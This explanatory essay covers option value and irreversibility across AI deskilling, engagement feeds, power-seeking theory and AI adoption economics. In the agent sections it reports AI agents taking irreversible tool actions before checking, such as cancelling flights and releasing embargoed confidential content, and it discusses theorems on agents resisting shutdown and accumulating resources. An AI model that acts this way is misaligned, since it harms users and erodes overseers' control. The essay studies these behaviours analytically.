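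*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) goes further and proposes an optional AI gate that turns back papers not ready for review, followed by several rounds of human judgment. Papers eliminated before the final round would get no written review. The proposal relies on simulations, and the paper recommends that conferences simulate any change before adopting it.

The evidence from ordinary office work is more encouraging. In a six-month experiment at 66 companies, published in 2025, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues gave randomly chosen employees an AI assistant for email, meetings and writing. By the second half, those who used it were spending about two hours less on email each week. Strangers were not sending them extra work now that it was easy to do so, which may be why they could keep the time they saved.

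### Feeds that maximize engagement

Social media users choose how to spend their attention, but ranking systems influence that choice by showing posts people are likely to click on, share or answer. In a study of about 800 Twitter users, published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts the platform's algorithm picked with the newest posts from accounts each user followed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, hostility fell, though the new ranking may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

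Two experiments by Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested whether the effects last after use stops. In the first, published in 2020, they paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Leaving freed about an hour a day for participants and made them slightly happier. Several weeks after the payments ended, participants were still using the app about 22% less than the control group.

In the second study, published in 2022, the researchers paid smartphone users to spend less time on social media and similar apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments. It was still 19 minutes lower in the following three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three after that. If the effect kept fading at that rate, it would halve every four or five weeks. The habit of using these apps therefore seems to last longer than a day but to be far from permanent. The researchers attributed 31% of social media use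 to self-control problems, so people would have preferred to use social media less.

Political effects may be harder to reverse. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 U.S. election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. A 2023 experiment on X (formerly Twitter) by Germain Gauthier and colleagues may help explain why. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions on some issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. They could have unfollowed those accounts, so the change was persistent but not irreversible.

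### Doctors' skill after AI assistance

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI systems that mark suspicious areas on the screen.

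In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A 6-point drop would mean that doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

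The researchers did not randomly assign patients or doctors, so the drop may have other causes. The review lists seasonal changes, differences between patients and trends over time. Venet Osmani, who studies medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier, rather than because they had lost skill. It is also hard to explain by deskilling alone why they found adenomas in only 25.3% of the procedures they did with AI, below the earlier rate without it.

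The review found no other study that directly measured what happens to clinicians' performance when the AI is absent. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since used a prospective trial, which can set its comparisons in advance, to study doctors with different levels of experience. The Polish result alone is too weak to establish how much skill doctors lose, or how quickly they could regain it.

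Some people learn from AI instead. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors. In a larger study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned good answers from its suggestions, whereas an AI that draws a box on the screen to show a doctor where to look may not teach the doctor how to find the next adenoma.

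### When attention behaves like a stock

The open-access model fits bug reports and paper submissions well. The harm comes from crowding and ends soon after the senders stop, as curl's maintainers found in July. Nobody has to preserve attention for the future the way the United States once stored helium.

The stock model becomes useful when overload makes people leave. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a journal that rejected a paper unread because it had no reviewing capacity left. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months and was refusing more requests than ever. Each refusal leaves more work for the remaining reviewers, some of whom may then refuse too. Journals can recruit replacements, but new reviewers need time to learn what experienced ones know, so a month's break does more good before people quit than afterwards.

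Skill also differs from helium in that people keep it by using it. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to work without AI has to schedule some procedures without it, and those patients get worse care. If the gap between 25.3% and 22.4% in the Polish centers was due to AI, doing a fifth of colonoscopies unassisted would mean missing adenomas in about 6 more patients per 1,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI will be unavailable and how much practice doctors need, which nobody has yet measured well.

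## AI agents designed to keep future options open

A hospital that schedules some colonoscopies without AI gives up a little accuracy now so that its doctors can still work without AI later. Computer scientists have tried to design AI agents that also keep future options open, by rewarding them for finishing a task while leaving other tasks possible. Some of the same researchers worry that agents will keep their own options open by taking resources that people need.

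### Why agents with different goals might want the same resources

The worry that AI agents will try to stay on and gather resources, whatever their goals, goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Tarsney (2025) summarizes their argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone has switched it off. Money, energy and computing help with almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. If it holds, people can predict this behavior without knowing an agent's goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, repeats an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances of proving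 a mathematical conjecture.

In 2021 Alexander Turner, who wrote that thesis, and four colleagues proved a theorem about part of this argument. Their agent moves between states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent is given these numbers and follows the route with the largest total reward, where later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two machines, where it can stay at either machine indefinitely. A very patient agent will choose whichever of these three outcomes has the highest reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent enters the room in the other four. If the room had nine machines, the agent would enter it in nine cases out of ten.

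The theorem generalizes this kind of counting. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either region any other way. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favor the action with more options as favor the other.

The 2021 paper also defines how much power an agent has in a state s:

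Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and E is an average over possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent with γ close to 1 has a power of about 1/2 in the shutdown state and 2/3 in the room, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. Power is therefore the average of a maximum, like the value of waiting for news in the two-period model.

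Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### What the theorem assumes about goals

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, so we may learn little about the agents they build by counting reward functions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of rearranging how much the person values each option favor a crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit one.

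Thorstad also shows that a designer could use the same counting to steer the agent somewhere harmless. Suppose that, instead of shutting down, the agent in the example can enter a network of eight places where it counts sheep forever. By the same counting, it would go there in eight cases out of ten. If a sensible agent would instead treat the eight places much like a single shutdown state, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

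Thorstad also objects that language models already understand a good deal about what people want. For example, GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer sooner. Turner had already addressed this kind of objection in his thesis, where he argues that an agent may know what people want and still pursue something else. He has also qualified how the theorem describes agents. In a footnote to *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) warn that treating a reward function as an agent's goal can be misleading, because rewards in training mostly reinforce whatever computation led to them.

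Even an agent that values its options need not take everything. Thorstad says he finds money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. In the example, the agent enters the room, but the theorem does not imply that it will seize every machine in the building. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

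Tarsney defends a limited version of the original claim. If one position offers an agent everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no general answer to which position is more powerful. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

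| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome but one is fine | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is any good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are the agent's chances of getting an outcome it likes. Nobody can tell which position the agent will prefer unless they know which kind of goal it has.

Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. The agent might still not try if its prospects were already very good or if trying meant giving up a great deal. The prediction is much less useful in a world of many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky.

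### Rewarding an agent for what it can still do

An agent can close off options without seeking power. If its only goal is to carry a box across a room quickly, it may knock over a vase on the way. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone.

One simple remedy is to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that this fails when the task itself is irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette can't return to the start, so it loses the same reward whether it only breaks the eggs or also sets the kitchen on fire.

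Three later methods measure how much the agent can still do. Two of them use the number of steps, n, that the agent would need to reach a given state from its current state. The quantity γⁿ is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if the state is farther away, and 0 if the agent can never reach it. Let m be the number of steps the agent would need under the *baseline*, in which it has done nothing since the start.

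*Relative reachability*, from earlier work by Krakovna and others, penalizes the agent for states that it has made harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, γᵐ − γⁿ)

*Attainable utility preservation*, Alexander Turner's method, gives the agent N extra goals and checks how much each action changes its ability to pursue them. If R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, the agent instead receives

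R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most it could achieve on extra goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The designer sets λ, the weight of the penalty. The extra goals can be random, because an action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many random goals has probably changed a lot else too.

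Krakovna and colleagues imagine that, after finishing its task, the agent will receive a second one, which is to reach some state chosen at random. Its extra reward is

β × D × average over all states of γⁿ

where β is the weight of future tasks, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. They then add the baseline by replacing γⁿ with the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, so the agent gets credit for a future task only as far as it would have been possible anyway. If chance plays no part in the environment, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The penalty max(0, γᵐ − γⁿ) equals γᵐ minus the smaller of the two, and the agent can't affect γᵐ.

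### A vase and someone else's lunch

An invented example shows what the baseline does. An agent starts at the top left of a grid with two rows of three squares and has to reach the top right. The direct route takes two moves but breaks a vase on the square in between, while the route along the bottom row takes four moves and avoids the vase. Beside the starting square, a conveyor belt is carrying lunch to a person, who will eat it during the agent's first move unless the agent uses that move to take it off the belt. The agent can put the lunch back later.

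The agent can be on any of six squares if the vase is broken, but only five if it is intact, because stepping on the sixth breaks it. The lunch is either eaten or uneaten, so there are 2 × (5 + 6) = 22 states. Nobody can repair the vase or bring back an eaten lunch. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that γ is so close to 1 that every reachable state counts as 1. If the agent does nothing, the vase stays intact, the person eats the lunch, and 11 states remain reachable.

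Suppose β is 1 and the agent loses 0.01 of reward for each move. The last two columns show the extra reward at the end of the task, minus the reward lost to moves.

| Outcome | Moves | States still reachable | Of these, reachable by default | Reward without baseline | Reward with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, lunch eaten | 4 | 11 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Vase intact, lunch taken | 5 | 22 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
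| Vase broken, lunch eaten | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Vase broken, lunch taken | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Without the baseline, the agent goes around the vase but takes the lunch, because an uneaten lunch leaves twice as many states within reach. No value of β makes this agent leave both alone in this grid. With the baseline, the agent gains nothing from taking the lunch, so it leaves both alone as long as β is above about 0.09.

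Attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent for taking the lunch. Taking it makes 11 more states reachable than doing nothing would, and the formula uses absolute values, so gains in ability are penalized as well as losses. The method would also penalize an agent for gathering money or computing power it didn't need. The baseline in the other two methods only removes the reward for such gains.

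Choosing a baseline is difficult. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A method that compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on gives the agent no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Comparing with doing nothing from the start avoids this problem. But an agent driving a car has no obvious way to do nothing, and doing nothing can also have bad results that the agent then has no incentive to prevent.

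### How far the methods scaled

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in small grids like this one, including a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. In another grid, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. In the largest grids, it had to collect coins among several boxes. The table gives the average number of times per run that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

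| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

After a million practice runs, the exact method worked perfectly with two boxes, but it ran out of memory with three. A small neural network that estimated the rewards could handle three boxes, but agents using it still caused about one side effect per run.

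Turner and colleagues scored attainable utility preservation on 1,000 random goals that an agent would learn only after ten moves. An agent using the method did better than an ordinary agent on 78% of the goals in a grid with a box, but on only 49% in a grid with a person to avoid. They could not explain the difference. According to Turner's thesis, the method also works in SafeLife, a much more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life, without making agents worse at their tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from overseers such as smaller models.

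### Adding later information

These methods resemble quasi-option value in rewarding an agent for not committing itself. But in the future-task method, the agent never learns what the second task is, or anything else that could change its plans, so it has no reason to wait for more information before deciding.

The methods also don't measure what the options are worth. Quasi-option value is zero when no new information could change the planner's choice, but a reachability penalty for converting the land would be the same whether or not it could. Krakovna and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, as high as they could while still letting the agent complete its task, so their agent preserves as much as possible, whether or not anyone is likely to want it.

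Turner and colleagues consider how to add learning, using a model in which the agent doesn't know its true goal until a person reveals it. The agent's best initial plan maximizes the sum of its average reward before it learns the goal and the expected value of the best plan afterward. The two-period example has the same form, with 0 + 70 for waiting and 5 + 50 for converting.

If the person has the same probability p of revealing the goal at each step, the agent should act as if the reward for each state were

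R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V\*(s)]

and use a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The first term is the average immediate reward over all the goals the person might have, and the second is what the state would be worth once the agent knew the goal. If p is close to zero, the second term hardly matters. An agent that expects to wait almost forever for instructions has little reason to keep its options open for them.

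A designer would therefore have to estimate which goals people may turn out to have and how soon they will reveal them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the possible goals are hard to specify. In their model, the agent can't ask questions or experiment, and the person reveals the whole goal correctly in a single message. A real assistant can usually ask, so its designer would also have to decide when a question is worth the interruption.

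### Whose options count

All of these formulas measure what the agent can do. Suppose an agent changes the password to a company's files and doesn't share the new one. The agent can still do everything it could do before, so relative reachability imposes almost no penalty, even though the employees have lost access to their own work. Similarly, an agent that reserved part of a shared computing budget in case it needed more later would keep its own options open and leave less for everyone else.

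Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own power in an environment shared with people may prevent them from correcting it. Having the agent learn its goal from people could make this worse if it valued its ability to pursue its current goal rather than the one people will reveal.

Power isn't always rival in the way fish are. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting a particular result only if the others can't block it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also have a reason to disempower others.

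A designer could instead measure what the people affected by the agent can still do. In the password example, this would reveal the loss immediately. But the designer would have to decide whose options to include and how to weigh them when they conflict. Keeping Hells Canyon wild preserved options for visitors but removed them for power companies, and counting reachable states could not have shown which mattered more.

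### Which tool actions people can undo

Language-model agents act through software tools that send emails, edit files or transfer money, and nobody can list all the states that might result. Some recent work therefore examines whether individual actions can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 tools into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
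| R0 | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Another person's help, or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | 115 |

The classes approximate the restoration cost c in the two-period model. By this count, 57% of the tools that change anything do so irreversibly. Sending a message to an outsider is in R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the outsider may already have read it.

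The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi made with AI help, and are far from settled. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were higher. The drafts also differed from the tools' own safety labels in 118 of 481 comparable cases. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the setting. For example, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

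Undoing an action can also harm someone else. In tests with text files, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased whatever another person had written since. An agent that valued only its ability to restore the original file would not take that loss into account. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

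Asking a person to approve risky actions uses up their attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied one approval rule to 1,209 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which involved an attack. The rule would have required approval 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

A program can also block actions without asking anyone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) score each action from 0 to 1 by how well a further action could reverse it. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible action, and the program blocks anything below 0.80. They tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gains were largest for weaker models in the airline tasks, while the strongest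 model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

Task scores don't directly measure how much harm the program prevented. A fixed threshold can also block irreversible actions that the agent should take, such as cancelling an order when that is what the customer wants. Similarly, in the two-period model, converting the land at once is right if the immediate payoff is large enough.

### Agents that act before they check

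Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents can tell when they should not act. They built an automated system that used language models to generate 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, so the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right.

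The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have done. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something, holding back correctly 58.5% of the time on tasks that involved such changes and 61.8% of the time on tasks that only asked for information. Newer models, including the strongest of late 2026, may do better.

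Some agents canceled a traveler's flight and only then found that they could not book the replacement. Suppose the original flight is worth 100 to the traveler and the replacement 120, and there is a 70% chance that the replacement has a free seat. Canceling first is worth 0.7 × 120 = 84 on average. Checking first is worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 114 and takes one search. The two-period model fits this case better than most because the agent can get the information before the irreversible step and loses almost nothing by waiting for it.

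The agents often went ahead after seeing a reason to stop. In tasks where that reason appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent. GPT-5.4 quoted a label that marked a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumors is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when it has tools. But these failures are not evidence of power-seeking either, because the agents were careless with other people's options rather than trying to expand their own.

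## Economic models of how fast to adopt AI while its harms are still being learned

A government deciding how fast a country should adopt AI often can't check for harms in advance, because some may appear only after many people are using it. Two economic models lead to opposite advice. In one, people learn of the dangers as time passes, and society should adopt AI slowly. In the other, people learn of them only by using AI, so slow adoption can leave them hidden.

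### When time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. They call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have harmful uses across the economy, and their examples include mass unemployment, disinformation and AI-aided cyberattacks. After a disaster, sectors return to the old technology if they can, but some are stuck with the new one and its damage forever. Secondary schools, for instance, might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

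Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology, so learning is passive. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, the probability changes over time by

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck:

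yearly gain > μ × λ × η × (present value of the loss if stuck)

Here η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. If η is zero, the sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one.

In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and η is one half. The yearly damage in a sector is between one and five times what the sector produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula then gives these dates:

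| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of the sectors have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The faster-improving technology comes into use earlier but takes longer to reach every sector, because the damage grows with the technology's power. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about $71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is $500. Most of the $500 comes from damage more than a century away, so the wait of nearly 60 years depends on stuck sectors staying stuck forever.

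The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, and at 2.6% growth it is only about 11% better when the first sector adopts it. If it were 15% better from the start, the first sector would adopt it after about 6 years instead of 18, but the last would still take 37 years instead of 43.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first adopted. A single tax on all sectors slows adoption but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm.

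### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a two-period model with active learning. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. A planner who thinks there is a 35% chance of harm expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, since 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. After that period, the planner will know whether AI is harmful. If people can still give it up, the planner will keep it only if it is harmless, which adds an expected 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. The expected total is 0.25, so adopting AI everywhere is better than never adopting it, despite the expected loss in the first period.

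The table shows how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period, with no discounting. The last column assumes that laboratory tests have a 50% chance of finding any harm that exists, no matter how little AI is in use.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Use reveals harm, adoption reversible | Use reveals harm, adoption irreversible | Tests reveal harm, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
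| 20% | All | All | Two thirds | None |
| 28% | None | All | 43% | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

If adoption is irreversible and only use reveals harm, learning can push the planner in either direction. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere. One who expects to learn holds back a third, so that less of the economy is stuck if the news is bad. At 28%, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt none, and one who expects to learn adopts some in order to find out. That second effect covers only a narrow range, because at 29% the experiment already costs more than it is worth. (The formula in Gans's manuscript would extend the range to 33% here, but it seems to omit the comparison with never adopting AI.)

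If tests can reveal the harm, adopting AI early adds no information and may be impossible to reverse. The planner then waits in all four cases, as Acemoglu and Lensman would advise. So the two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about where information comes from, and neither tests those assumptions with measurements. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

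Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for products that behave the same way in and outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials, and less well for products that people respond to by changing their behavior. For example, OpenAI could test how well ChatGPT answered programming questions before releasing it, but could hardly have measured how many people would stop posting on Stack Overflow.

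The distinction also matters for pauses. A 2023 open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, six months without a disaster lowers its probability only from 20% to 19.6%, so the case for such a short pause depends almost entirely on what people would do during it. The letter asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to develop shared safety protocols.

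### Trying a tenth of the land

Environmental economists had a similar argument in the 1980s. In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman challenged Arrow and Fisher's conclusion that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for preserving land. Part of his challenge concerned land whose value people can discover only by developing some of it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that Freeman had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative. But they agreed that the case for some development is stronger if information comes only from development.

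They thought this was uncommon for environmental harms, which scientists can usually study without developing anything. An oil company, by contrast, has to drill off the California coast to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. Whether people need to develop land to get the information, and how much land, are questions of fact.

The two-period land example shows why the amount matters. Converting the whole tract at once is worth 55. Waiting is worth 70 if news arrives by itself, but only 50 if it doesn't. Suppose now that news comes only from converting land, and that converting a tenth is enough to reveal what the rest is worth. The planner can convert a tenth, see the result and then decide about the other nine tenths:

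0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 70 = 68.5

That is much better than 50 or 55. An equally informative smaller trial would be better still. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) explains that in Freeman's model, where any amount of development reveals everything, the best choice is either full development or the smallest possible trial. It also finds that the chance to learn by developing can lead people to preserve more. In the example, a planner who could not run a trial would convert the whole tract, because 55 is more than 50.

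The trial has to be informative, however. If converting a tenth reveals the land's value with probability s, and otherwise reveals nothing, the plan is worth

0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × (50 + 20s) = 50.5 + 18s

A trial on a tenth of the land is better than converting everything only if s, the probability of learning, is above one in four. If that probability instead equals the share of land converted, the trial is worth only 52.3. The planner should then convert five eighths of the land, which is worth 57.8.

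The trial also has to stay contained. If it might spread, like an escaped weed, and leave the whole tract worthless in the second period, it is better than converting everything only when the probability of escape is below about 20%. A company can cut off trial users of a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model that it has let people download.

Some harms appear only on a large scale, so a small trial may miss them. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but affects people's behavior more broadly once it is widely used. Trials that cover a whole country can reveal more. For example, Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States before Europe, which gave European websites some warning. But Gans notes that countries can learn from one another's policies, so each has too little reason to run the experiment itself.

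### Trials before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce information but causes more harm if the system is dangerous. In the model, the best policy is to allow immediate release when the expected harm is low. When the expected harm is high, the regulator should require a trial, then approve the system or order its withdrawal.

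A developer left to itself will test on too many people and release too readily, since it bears little of the harm and may be more optimistic than the rest of society. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of users, a developer that sees twice as much benefit in a trial, relative to its cost, will include up to four times as many people.

The textbook remedy, a tax equal to the damage, can fail when developers are optimistic about the harm. If the tax is charged after the damage, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the system anyway. If it is charged in advance, the regulator has to charge optimistic developers more to offset their optimism, so every developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users works regardless of what the developer believes.

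This conclusion depends on whether society or the developer estimates the harm correctly. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by society's estimate, which the regulator shares in their model. If the developer's more optimistic estimate is correct, the required trial only delays a good product.

Limited trials already exist in several industries. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator introduced "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies try products on a few customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators now use them. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as the kind of trial their model predicts. Glasswing is an example of a developer voluntarily limiting a release, but it doesn't show that developers will choose the right size of trial.

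A trial can be worthwhile even if the first release is irreversible. If a tenth of a piece of land is converted as a trial, that tenth is gone for good, but the trial can still be worthwhile because the other nine tenths remain unconverted. The claim that irreversibility leaves no role for trials, and that the regulator should simply allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest, is therefore too strong. A trial does lose its value if its effects spread to people who were not part of it.

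### Pilots inside companies

Companies also run trials of AI for their own benefit. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three options for a company, which are to deploy AI now, wait, or run a pilot. The company will see how much AI improves whether or not it runs a pilot, so this learning is passive. The pilot builds skills that the company can use later, such as preparing its data and checking the AI's output.

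Suppose a company's yearly earnings from AI equal its skill multiplied by the AI's capability, and full deployment costs 2. The company's skill is 0.8, and a pilot costing 0.12 would raise it to 1.2. If the AI's capability rises from 1 to 2 by next year, a company that waited without running the pilot could earn 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is less than the cost of deployment. A company that ran the pilot could earn 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, for a profit of 0.4 before subtracting the cost of the pilot. If the pilot produced an impressive demonstration but the company learned nothing it could reuse, the 0.12 would be wasted.

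Faster progress can make a company postpone full deployment in Tewari's model, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, but here the reason is that an early system may not be able to use later improvements. In one example with illustrative numbers, deploying now is worth −0.10 if the system captures 20% of those improvements, and a pilot is worth 0.12. If the system captures 80%, deploying now is worth 0.36. Tewari works for a company that invests in AI.

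Even a successful pilot project may reveal little about harm to others. For example, a newspaper could learn to produce articles cheaply with AI without learning how readers' trust changes when every newspaper does the same.

### What delay can destroy

The land in the example keeps its full value while the planner waits, but in practice delay can also cause lasting losses. In the 1990s the economists Charles Kolstad, Alistair Ulph and David Ulph studied this problem in climate policy, where both polluting and controlling pollution are hard to undo. They showed that the prospect of better information can justify either more or less pollution control now. The permanence of greenhouse gases strengthens the case for early control only if people might later want to remove more gas than they can.

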